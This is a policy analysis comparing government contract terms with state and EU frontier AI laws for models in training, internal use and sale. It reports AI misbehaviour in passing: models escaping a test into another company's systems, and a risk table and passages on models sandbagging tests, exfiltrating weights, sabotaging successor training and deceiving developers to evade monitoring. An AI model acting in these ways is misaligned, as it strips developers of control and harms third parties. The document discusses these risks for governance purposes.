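# Frontier AI risks that lie outside any government sale

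## What a government purchase can require and where frontier risk arises

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Governments buy access to these models for office work, software development and military planning, and they can set purchase conditions, which are requirements a supplier must meet to sell to government.

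In the United States, such conditions now set much of AI policy. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, describes a year-long shift toward "regulation by contract" and judges it inadequate, partly because a contract binds only the parties who signed it. Frontier laws such as California's SB 53 place safety duties on developers of frontier models whether or not they have sold anything to the state. How far purchase conditions could replace such laws depends largely on when the risk arises, because a contract requires something to sell, and a frontier model can do damage before it leaves the company building it.

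### One model from training to sale

OpenAI published a series of notes on GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026, which makes it a convenient model to follow.

A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains it further. Part of Astra's training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Some of these tasks let the model run code or use other tools, so a model in training can act on real computers and, if its isolation fails, on other people's. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused new training for two weeks after some of its models, not including Astra, broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

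Internal testing overlaps with training. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. By September 1, the company had determined that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions that the model found and used two previously unknown flaws during one evaluation.

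The next stage is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model for its own work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass tests of their behavior and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them more widely as coding agents. Internal deployment lasted roughly six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Some models never leave this stage because they are research models, which a company builds for internal use or study and does not intend to release.

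OpenAI released Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organizations, with paying users and developers to follow "in the coming days," according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A week later, OpenAI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's central buying, announced a new sales agreement that runs from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) lists Astra among the tools on offer. GSA attached its own AI terms, which it describes as a safeguard for government data.

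Agencies may have had Astra somewhat before October, because OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT to them under an earlier offer. Federal customers got the company's GPT-5.6 models under the existing product authorization one day after their July 9 release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). Even on that faster route, a contract could not have covered Astra until early September. For about four weeks before that, OpenAI held a model that it suspected had Critical hacking ability, but there was no product for a contract term to govern. The government did have a contract with the company during those weeks, and much of the argument over purchase conditions depends on the difference between contract terms that govern a product and terms that govern the company.

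The stages also overlap. A developer usually has several models at different stages, and a contract for one does not cover the others. On August 28, six days before Astra's release, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back. The runs it had delayed longest were for future versions of the model.

### What can go wrong at each stage

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives a common grouping of catastrophic AI risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behavior by the model. Theft of model weights also belongs on this list, because anyone who copies the weights, which are the numbers set during training, has the model and can remove its safeguards.

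| Harm | Training and internal testing | Internal deployment | Release and sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons assistance | Staff use versions without safety filters | The same, with more staff and more uses | Customers get past the safeguards |
| Cyberattack | A model with tools escapes its test environment | Staff misuse the model, or it attacks unprompted | Customers misuse the model, or it exceeds their instructions |
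| Loss of control | A model hides its abilities or tampers with its training | A model sabotages research or the training of its successor | A model acts against its users or evades monitoring |
| Theft of weights | Possible from the first saved copy | More people and systems have access | Still possible, from the systems that serve customers |

Even weapons assistance, which seems the harm most tied to public release, could come from a model used only inside a developer. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research, and an employee with access to one has no refusals to get around. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists these versions among the ways internal systems run with fewer safeguards than the ones customers see. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises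 a related worry that a few insiders could use highly capable systems to gather power with nobody outside watching.

Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot readily stop. Delaney and colleagues describe models that deliberately underperform in tests, copy their own weights out of the company, or corrupt the data and code that will train the next model. Such corruption requires no customer, and they warn that it could compound over time and be hard to detect. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

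The risk of theft is more evenly balanced between internal and publicly sold models. Delaney and colleagues think a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one on public sale, and may be harder. But the internal model is usually more capable, which makes it more valuable to steal.

Releasing a model greatly widens exposure, from a company's staff to anyone with an account, although it also brings in outside testers and researchers who may find faults. A sale to an agency adds much less, because the agency's employees get a model that the public already has. The sale newly exposes only the government's own data and systems, which are worth protecting but are a small part of the table.

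### How a purchase condition binds

Congress can write a purchase condition into a statute, a president can order one, and the agencies that buy can draft their own. Although it doesn't concern AI, the Federal Register's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026) shows how such a condition works. It contains a clause that President Trump directed agencies to put in their contracts, forbidding what the order defines as racially discriminatory diversity, equity and inclusion activities. The contractor must open its books and records to the agency. The clause also goes into subcontracts and the subcontracts below them, a practice known as flow-down. A contractor that breaches the clause can lose the contract and its eligibility for future ones.

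A condition has no effect until it is in a contract. The law firm McDermott (2026) reports that agencies had to include the diversity clause in new solicitations from April 24, 2026 and add it to existing contracts by July 24. Other conditions apply only when a contract is next signed. The federal flyer *Section 889 Implementation* explains that a ban on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment has no effect on an ordinary contract until the government extends it or awards a new one. Standing contracts under which agencies place orders over time are an exception.

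If a supplier breaks a term, the government can end the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination* (2026), part of the main rulebook for federal buying, directs officials to first send a notice giving the supplier a chance to fix the problem, unless the failure is late delivery. The preferred remedy is then to buy something similar elsewhere and charge the supplier for the extra cost. This helps a buyer left without its goods, but it comes after the failure and does not recover stolen weights. The rule also permits termination only when it serves the government's interests, and an agency that has come to depend on a model may decide that it does not.

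Debarment makes a company ineligible for government contracts generally. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.406-2 Causes for debarment* (2026) lists serious breaches of contract, but also antitrust violations and unpaid federal taxes above $10,000, which may be unrelated to the goods being sold. It also includes any other cause serious enough to affect a contractor's "present responsibility". An official could perhaps stretch that to cover reckless handling of a dangerous model. But debarment is discretionary, and the regulation allows it only to protect the government, not to punish.

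The False Claims Act adds a financial threat by making contractors liable for false claims on government money, and it lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. The diversity clause has contractors acknowledge that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them, so that the act can apply. The Justice Department has used the act since 2021 against contractors that allegedly broke cybersecurity promises, and SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* reports that whistleblowers increasingly drive these cases, sometimes where the agency had noticed nothing. Of all the remedies, this one looks the best suited to conduct inside an AI company, where an engineer may know what no contracting officer could, but it applies only if the company has made a promise to the government and billed it.

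A company that does not sell to the government makes no such promise and has no eligibility to lose. Even a company that does sell may decide to walk away. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models, which is the opposite of imposing a safety condition. Anthropic refused. On February 27 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, as Tillipman recounts. Anthropic had begun using Mythos Preview internally three days earlier, and it announced the model on April 7. The dispute did not stop Anthropic from going ahead with a frontier model. This is one case, and a supplier that depended mainly on government work would have had more to lose.

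Pete Waterman directs the federal program that authorizes cloud services for agencies. After the Hugging Face breach, he said that companies with such an approach to security did not belong in the federal marketplace and should not be selling software to anyone, Nextgov/FCW reported. His program has a say only over the federal marketplace.

### Product terms and company-wide conditions

A purchase condition can take two forms, and the telecommunications ban in Section 889 of a 2018 defense law contains both. Part A, in force since August 2019, is a product term, which governs the thing being sold. For example, it stops an agency from buying security cameras for its lobby from Hikvision, one of the Chinese manufacturers the ban names. Part B, in force since August 2020, is a company-wide condition, which governs how the supplier behaves beyond what it sells. It stops the agency from hiring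 a landscaping firm that relies on Hikvision cameras to guard the firm's depot, even if the cameras never come near a federal building. According to *Section 889 Policies*, Part B covers any contractor that uses the equipment as an essential part of any system, subject to exceptions and waivers.

For AI, a product term might control what ChatGPT does with an agency's documents. A company-wide condition might require a supplier to isolate the test environments of all its models, including those it never plans to release, before it can sell any of them to the government. In principle, such a condition could cover every stage of development back to the training run. Company-wide conditions already have a precedent in procurement, since Congress has applied them to landscapers.

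How far a clause reaches beyond the contract work depends largely on its drafting. The diversity clause opens with the words "In connection with the performance of work under this contract", but its definition of forbidden conduct covers a company's hiring, promotions and dealings with vendors. A contractor can argue that the opening words limit the clause to contract work, and the government can cite the definition in reply. A safety clause with the same opening would be open to the same dispute over any model the government had not bought.

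Checking compliance is harder still. Under Part B, the contractor reports, after a reasonable inquiry, whether it uses the equipment, and cameras are fairly easy to count. But Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot independently tell which internal systems an AI company has, what they can do or how staff use them. A right to inspect records, like the one in the diversity clause, would narrow that gap if the agency had people who knew which records to ask for.

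### Four questions for any case

How far a purchase condition could have gone in a particular case comes down to four questions.

1. Was there a sale? This means a government contract for the model that posed the risk, at the time when it posed it.
2. Did any product term apply?
3. Could a company-wide condition have applied? The developer must sell something to the government, or want to, and the condition must reach conduct outside the contract.
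4. Did any law apply, with or without a contract?

In mid-August 2026, for example, OpenAI suspected Astra's abilities but had not yet released the model. OpenAI planned to let government agencies test it, but a test is not a purchase, so there was nothing for a product term to govern. A company-wide condition could have applied because OpenAI was already a federal supplier, and one as broad as Part B would have covered Astra's training and testing. SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, though Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan.

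## What frontier laws require when nothing is sold

California's SB 53 applied to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, before OpenAI had released the model to anyone. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice.

As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state frontier AI laws in effect. It took effect on January 1, 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its start date as January 1, 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois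 Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). That law, SB 315, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its main requirements don't apply until 2028. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025.

### Who the laws cover

The three state laws share nearly all of their definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer, with many more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, so a company that sells no AI could qualify, while a well-funded laboratory with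 no revenue would not.

These laws target catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
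- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it includes training runs and stored weights. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

The European Union's (2024) act is broader. It addresses systemic risk, which includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. The act presumes that a model poses such risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

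| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | More than 10^25 operations |
| Revenue for the fullest duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same | No minimum |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
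| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025).

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

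### Duties and their triggers

The central duty in California, Illinois and New York is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a company's plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. A large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, although it decides what commitments to include. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York has no such provision, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

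New York and Illinois also require a large developer to register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, so the duty can start with training. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day. Under a roughly equivalent rule in the EU act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends.

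A developer must issue a transparency report when it releases a model, and a large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. All three states define deployment as making a model available to a third party, which includes putting the weights online for free. The definition excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, such as giving it to an outside tester.

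The table sorts the main duties by trigger.

| Trigger | California | New York | Illinois | EU act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a covered developer | Safety framework; truthful statements; whistleblower protection | Safety framework; truthful statements | Safety framework; truthful statements; whistleblower protection; yearly outside audit | Safety framework |
| Training a model | None | Registration | Registration | Notice to the Commission; risk assessment during development |
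| Internal deployment | Regular risk summaries | Regular risk summaries | Regular risk summaries | No separate duty |
| Release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Model report |
| Incident | Report within 15 days; 24-hour warning of imminent danger | Report within 72 hours; 24-hour warning | Report within 72 hours; 24-hour warning | Serious-incident report |
| **Total duties** | 7 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
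| **Duties that need no release** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4, if the act covers the model |

None of the 23 duties in the three states depends on a sale, to a government or anyone else. Twenty arise without any release. The other three are the transparency reports, which a free release triggers just as a paid one does.

The count of duties shows when the laws apply, but not how much danger each duty removes. Registering a company's address counts as much as a yearly audit, and someone who split the duties differently would get a different total.

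A contract term that covers only the product could require a supplier to report incidents involving the model an agency has bought, but it could reproduce little else on this list. A company-wide condition could reproduce most of the list, since a company can promise a customer that it will publish a framework, send risk summaries or hire an auditor. However, that condition would bind only companies that wanted the government's business.

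A federal contract can also weaken California's SB 53, which does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If such a contract barred a developer from disclosing anything about a classified system, for example, the developer could argue that it need not report an incident involving that system to California. The New York and Illinois laws have no such clause.

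### California's summaries of internal risk

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its frontier models. Of the duties in frontier laws, this one is aimed most directly at models without customers.

The default interval is three months, but California lets the developer choose "another reasonable schedule" and tell the office in writing. The office cannot veto that schedule, although it could presumably dispute whether it is reasonable. New York's final law is stricter because its office must agree to any other schedule. The Illinois wording also refers to agreement by the state agency, but it is unclear whether the agency must approve the schedule itself or only later updates.

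SB 53 leaves the contents of an assessment to the company's framework, which must describe how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use. A vague framework would probably lead to vague summaries, and the state could not reject them as inadequate because the law sets no standard for what an assessment must contain.

Even a thorough summary may reach the state only after a model's release. If OpenAI had sent one on July 1, 2026 and planned the next for October 1, its August 7 warning about Astra's hacking ability and the model's September 3 release would both have fallen in between. The first summary to mention that ability could have reached the state four weeks after the release, and the state would have learned more from OpenAI's website.

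SB 53 also specifies little about what should happen after a summary arrives. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, and it may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The office must restrict access to internal-use summaries, but the law doesn't require it to review them or expressly allow it to share them. Kwon and Casper write that both California and New York allow regulators to pass reports on. New York's permission covers the summaries, but California's covers only incident reports and reports from employees. If California officials read something alarming about an unreleased model, they might have to work out whether they could warn a federal agency.

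### What counts as an incident

A developer of any size must report a critical safety incident, which SB 53 defines as any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
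- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

California requires developers to report an incident before anyone has suffered harm only if a model deceived its developer. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to tell the state unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. The developer also would not have to report a model that escaped its test environment and entered another company's systems, unless the escape led to such harm or the model also deceived the developer. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 led to calls to amend the definition of a reportable incident.

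This high bar for reporting is a serious weakness for models in training or internal use. Stolen weights may cause harm years later and in another country, and the developer may never learn that the theft led to it. Loss of control is also easiest to deal with before it injures anyone. The high bar spares the state many minor reports, but it can also exclude the theft of frontier weights, which is a serious incident.

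New York and Illinois adopted the same four reportable events as California but set a shorter deadline. Developers must report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days from discovery in California. They still don't have to report events that fall outside the definition. A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would drop the harm requirement for three of its four triggers, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

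SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes weight theft that damages only property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects but does not change what the company must report.

### Unreleased models under the EU act

The EU act ties a provider's duties to "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU, whether paid or free. Clifford Chance lists examples from the Commission's guidelines, such as copying the model onto a customer's infrastructure or uploading it to a public catalogue for download. On a plain reading, a model that only the developer's own staff use has not been placed on the market.

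Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a company's model counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An in-house coding agent combines a model with tools and an interface, so it could well be such a system. A recital explains how to read a law but does not impose duties by itself.

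The recital then makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Frontier developers probably cannot use this exception, because the recital also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise describes the exception as available only to models without systemic risk.

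The research exemptions are the harder limit on the act's scope. The act does not apply to research, testing or development activity before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. It also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A developer could argue that a model that writes training code or designs experiments is a research tool. Kwon and Casper respond that speeding up commercial model development is product work and should not qualify. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, also rejects the narrow reading of the act, arguing that companies normally build their internal models into systems. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and considers the question open.

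The case for coverage seems strong once staff rely on a model for everyday work, because the company can then hardly claim that the model is only for research. The case is much weaker for a model that only a research team uses, such as one that a company trains to misbehave so that its scientists can study it. Location may also decide whether a model is covered, since a developer that used a model only in its California offices could argue that it had not put anything into service in the EU.

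The Code of Practice cannot settle any of this, because it applies only to models that the act already covers and only to companies that sign it. Kwon and Casper point to a measure that requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks along the "entire model lifecycle", including the phases before release. Signatories must also report serious incidents throughout the lifecycle, and the Code's list of risk sources includes a model's ability to automate AI research, as Pistillo notes. The Code therefore adds duties during the training of a model intended for European customers. But the act may exempt a research model that its developer will never release, in which case the Code would not apply either.

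### Unclear scope and changing models

Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) identifies three gaps in how frontier rules treat internal deployment: the scope is unclear, compliance checks happen at fixed moments while models keep changing, and regulators lack information.

On scope, the paper criticizes California and New York for not defining "extensively". Both states require a framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Illinois has since copied the phrase without a definition. The paper treats "extensively" as the threshold that triggers the states' duties on internal use, but the word appears only in the passage on reviewing risks. The duty to send internal-use summaries covers any internal use, and the duty to report incidents doesn't depend on use at all.

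The state laws do not define internal use, so it is unclear whether a model that practices tasks with real tools during a training run is already in use. A developer takes on its legal status when it begins training, but the model becomes a frontier model only after its training has passed 10^26 operations. Before that point, none of the three laws requires the developer to report incidents, although California's and Illinois's encourage it. If a company continues training an existing frontier model, the earlier operations count, so the new version is above the threshold from the start. The states also have no general research exemption like the EU's. SB 53 does not cover smaller research models, but it covers a large one even if nobody outside the company will ever use it.

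New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Kwon and Casper see this as a significant limit. It could be one for internal models, since a company can choose where its staff and servers are.

Their second criticism concerns timing. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools through February. By March the model may be considerably more capable, but if the company judged each change immaterial, nothing would have prompted a new disclosure. All three states let developers determine, in their own frameworks, when a changed model needs new disclosures. The EU's Code is somewhat better because it links new assessments to events such as more computing power or access to more tools, but the provider still judges whether a change is material.

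Calling California's summaries quarterly is, if anything, too generous, because the developer can set another schedule. New York improves on this modestly by requiring its office to agree to a different schedule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the safety framework requirement until January 1, 2028 but does not delay the summaries, so a developer must apparently start sending them a year before it must have the framework that would guide its assessments.

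### What regulators can find out

The lack of information is the most serious of the three gaps, because a regulator learns about an internal model mainly from its developer. When Kwon and Casper wrote, neither California nor New York had an independent way to check what companies reported. Officials in New York and Illinois will learn from registration which companies are building frontier models, but not which models those companies have.

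Employees could fill part of the gap by reporting problems. SB 53's special protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could leave out an engineer who notices something wrong with a training run. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois goes further, having amended its general law to bar any employer from retaliating against any employee who discloses a violation of the AI act in good faith.

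The largest change since January is Illinois's audit requirement. Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the section of the law covering the safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

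The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This addresses the information gap because the framework covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights. For the first time under a state law, someone outside the company could compare its promises about an unreleased model with its records. The auditor must report any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

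The audit also has limits. The auditor checks a developer against the law and the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass while running a dangerous model. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" and does not have to test any model. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the state does not accredit auditors. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict their note-taking, which protects secrets but could make a complicated internal system hard to follow. Because the audit happens once a year, auditors may discover a failure long after the model in question has been replaced.

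The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those grounds could cover much of what an auditor learns about an unreleased model, so officials may see less than the auditor did.

Kwon and Casper find that EU regulators receive mainly a high-level framework for internal models, because a company must submit the detailed model report only when it places a model on the market. This fits poorly with their argument that most internal models count as placed on the market once a company builds them into a working system, which would make the detailed report due for those models too. If that argument is wrong, the Commission may not be entitled even to the framework for a model that stays inside the company.

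New York may follow Illinois. Its new office can already write rules that require more reporting, and in May 2026 State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill, still in committee, that would require yearly outside audits. According to Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, the state would accredit the auditors, developers could use only accredited ones from 2029, and officials could inspect the unredacted report.

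## The US government's 2026 contract clause for language models

Since October 19, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) has required a new clause in its contracts for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is a product term that deals mainly with the data agencies put into a model and get out of it. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* described an early draft as the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what contractors must do when they use AI on federal work.

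GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulations before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause from late September and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA also planned to add it on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, its government-wide program for commercial products and services, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

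### From the March draft to the final text

The clause builds on memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, discusses three. M-25-21 sets general policy on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. M-26-04 implements President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which tells agencies to buy only LLMs that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. These memoranda instruct agencies, so a supplier has to follow them only once an agency has written them into a contract.

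On March 6, 2026, GSA released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. OMB had told agencies to favor American AI, but the draft prohibited foreign AI systems and components altogether. It also gave the government a license to use a contractor's AI for any lawful purpose, and made the contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the underlying AI.

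Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, gave the example of a company that sells a document tool built on Claude. Under the draft, that company would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance even if its only link to Anthropic was an ordinary commercial agreement. It would also have risked triple damages under the False Claims Act for conduct it had no practical way to check. She left open whether the leading AI companies would accept such terms, since federal contracts bring in only a small fraction of their revenue.

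GSA published a heavily revised draft on June 17 and received more than 75 comments on it over the summer.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Contractor's internal AI use | Covered during contract work | Covered unless incidental | Excluded, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |
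| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned | Ban removed | No ban reported |
| Companies further up the supply chain | Every provider of the AI | Companies in four defined roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Ideology | AI must be neutral, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a "dogma" | AI must be neutral | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |

Most of these changes responded to industry complaints. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency wanted to reduce duplicated paperwork, clarify what contractors had to do and make the clause more commercially workable. PSC (2026), a trade group for contractors, had objected that the June draft's flow-downs were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia argued more broadly that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

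The final text largely adopts Nvidia's principle that obligations should depend on who handles the data. This makes sense for protecting data, because a developer that never receives an agency's documents cannot leak them. But frontier AI laws apply to developers whether or not they handle government data, so the clause will usually miss the conduct those laws regulate.

Reactions to the final version were fairly positive. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation remained uneasy that the government could still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause leaves vague. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the June proposal. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thought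 parts of the final text could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

### The ban on refusals

One term in the March draft would have weakened safeguards by stating that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies". The draft also stated that compliance did not require retraining a model or changing its weights, so the ban seemed to target the controls around a model, such as filters and standing instructions, more than refusals learned in training. Tillipman points out that the two are hard to separate in practice.

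Those outer controls include filters that block help with weapons or hacking. An agency could have argued that such a filter was a discretionary policy, at least where no law required it. In California, SB 53 has an exception for conflicting federal contracts, so even a developer that had promised a filter in its safety framework could perhaps have dropped it for a federal customer without breaking the state law.

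In a joint letter on April 3, the advocacy groups CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) argued that vendors would have to let their systems answer regardless of the risk, with no clear technical way to comply. They predicted that the terms would strip out safeguards and deter responsible companies from selling to the government. They also criticized the draft's "eyes off" rule, which limited human review of government data, because it could stop a vendor from noticing a malfunction.

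The objection to the ban seems right, since removing a filter is the most obvious way to comply with a rule against refusals. The draft let an agency and a contractor agree to change the term for a particular order, but Tillipman expected most agencies to accept the standard wording.

The draft gives no reason for the ban. The closest statement of the government's thinking is the Pentagon's January AI strategy, which called for models available for "any lawful use" and free of vendors' usage policies. The strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". GSA released its draft about a week after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over such policies peaked.

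The government has a reasonable case. Congress and the courts already decide what an agency may lawfully do, and a vendor's policy can block legitimate work, such as a health agency's research on a dangerous virus. Tillipman also notes that some refusals only protect a vendor's reputation. However, the ban made no exception for refusals that protect against unreliable or dangerous answers.

GSA removed the ban in June, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), and neither Wiley nor Will reports that it returned in the final text. The law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that the June draft also narrowed the government's license to the work defined in the contract and to the model's commercially available features. The final clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict,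 but without the ban it contains much less that a vendor's safety policy could conflict with.

### What the final clause governs

The clause applies when the government is buying an LLM, or a product such as a chatbot, agent or document tool in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. If an agency buys ChatGPT to summarize case files, for example, the clause covers the files, the prompts and the summaries.

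The final text also defines "government usage context" as records that reveal how the government works or what it is working on. A log showing that an office had suddenly begun asking about one country's ports might qualify, even if no single question was sensitive.

According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), when a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and anything it custom-built for the government, including "fine-tuned model weights", and document the deletion.

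The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate an LLM processing government data as part of the purchase. It must use its best efforts to vet them, a lighter burden than in the March draft, which made it responsible for every provider. In Tillipman's example, the clause would probably still cover Anthropic if the company hosted the model and received the agency's prompts. It probably would not cover a developer whose downloaded model ran entirely on the contractor's own servers.

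The clause sets short deadlines for reporting a narrow range of events. A contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. The June draft also required contractors to report incidents that affected the handling of government data within 72 hours, and then to provide daily updates. Both deadlines are much shorter than California's for critical safety incidents, but California's rules cover different events. A leak of an agency's prompts could require a report to GSA even if it fell far outside California's definition.

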